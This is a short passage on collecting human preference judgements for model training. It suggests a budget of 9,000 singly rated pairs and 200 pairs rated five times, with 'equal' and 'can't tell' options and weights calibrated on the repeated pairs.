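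On a limited budget, mixing single and repeated judgements makes more sense than using the most expensive form everywhere. With 10,000 judgements, a developer could collect one judgement on each of 9,000 pairs and five on each of 200 others. The single judgements would cover many topics. Their form would have separate buttons for "equal" and "can't tell", then ask which answer the rater would pick if they had to. In training, the developer could count "equal" as half a win for each answer and give less weight to the picks of raters who couldn't tell. The developer could use the 200 pairs with five judgements to measure how often those picks match other people's choices, and set their weight accordingly.
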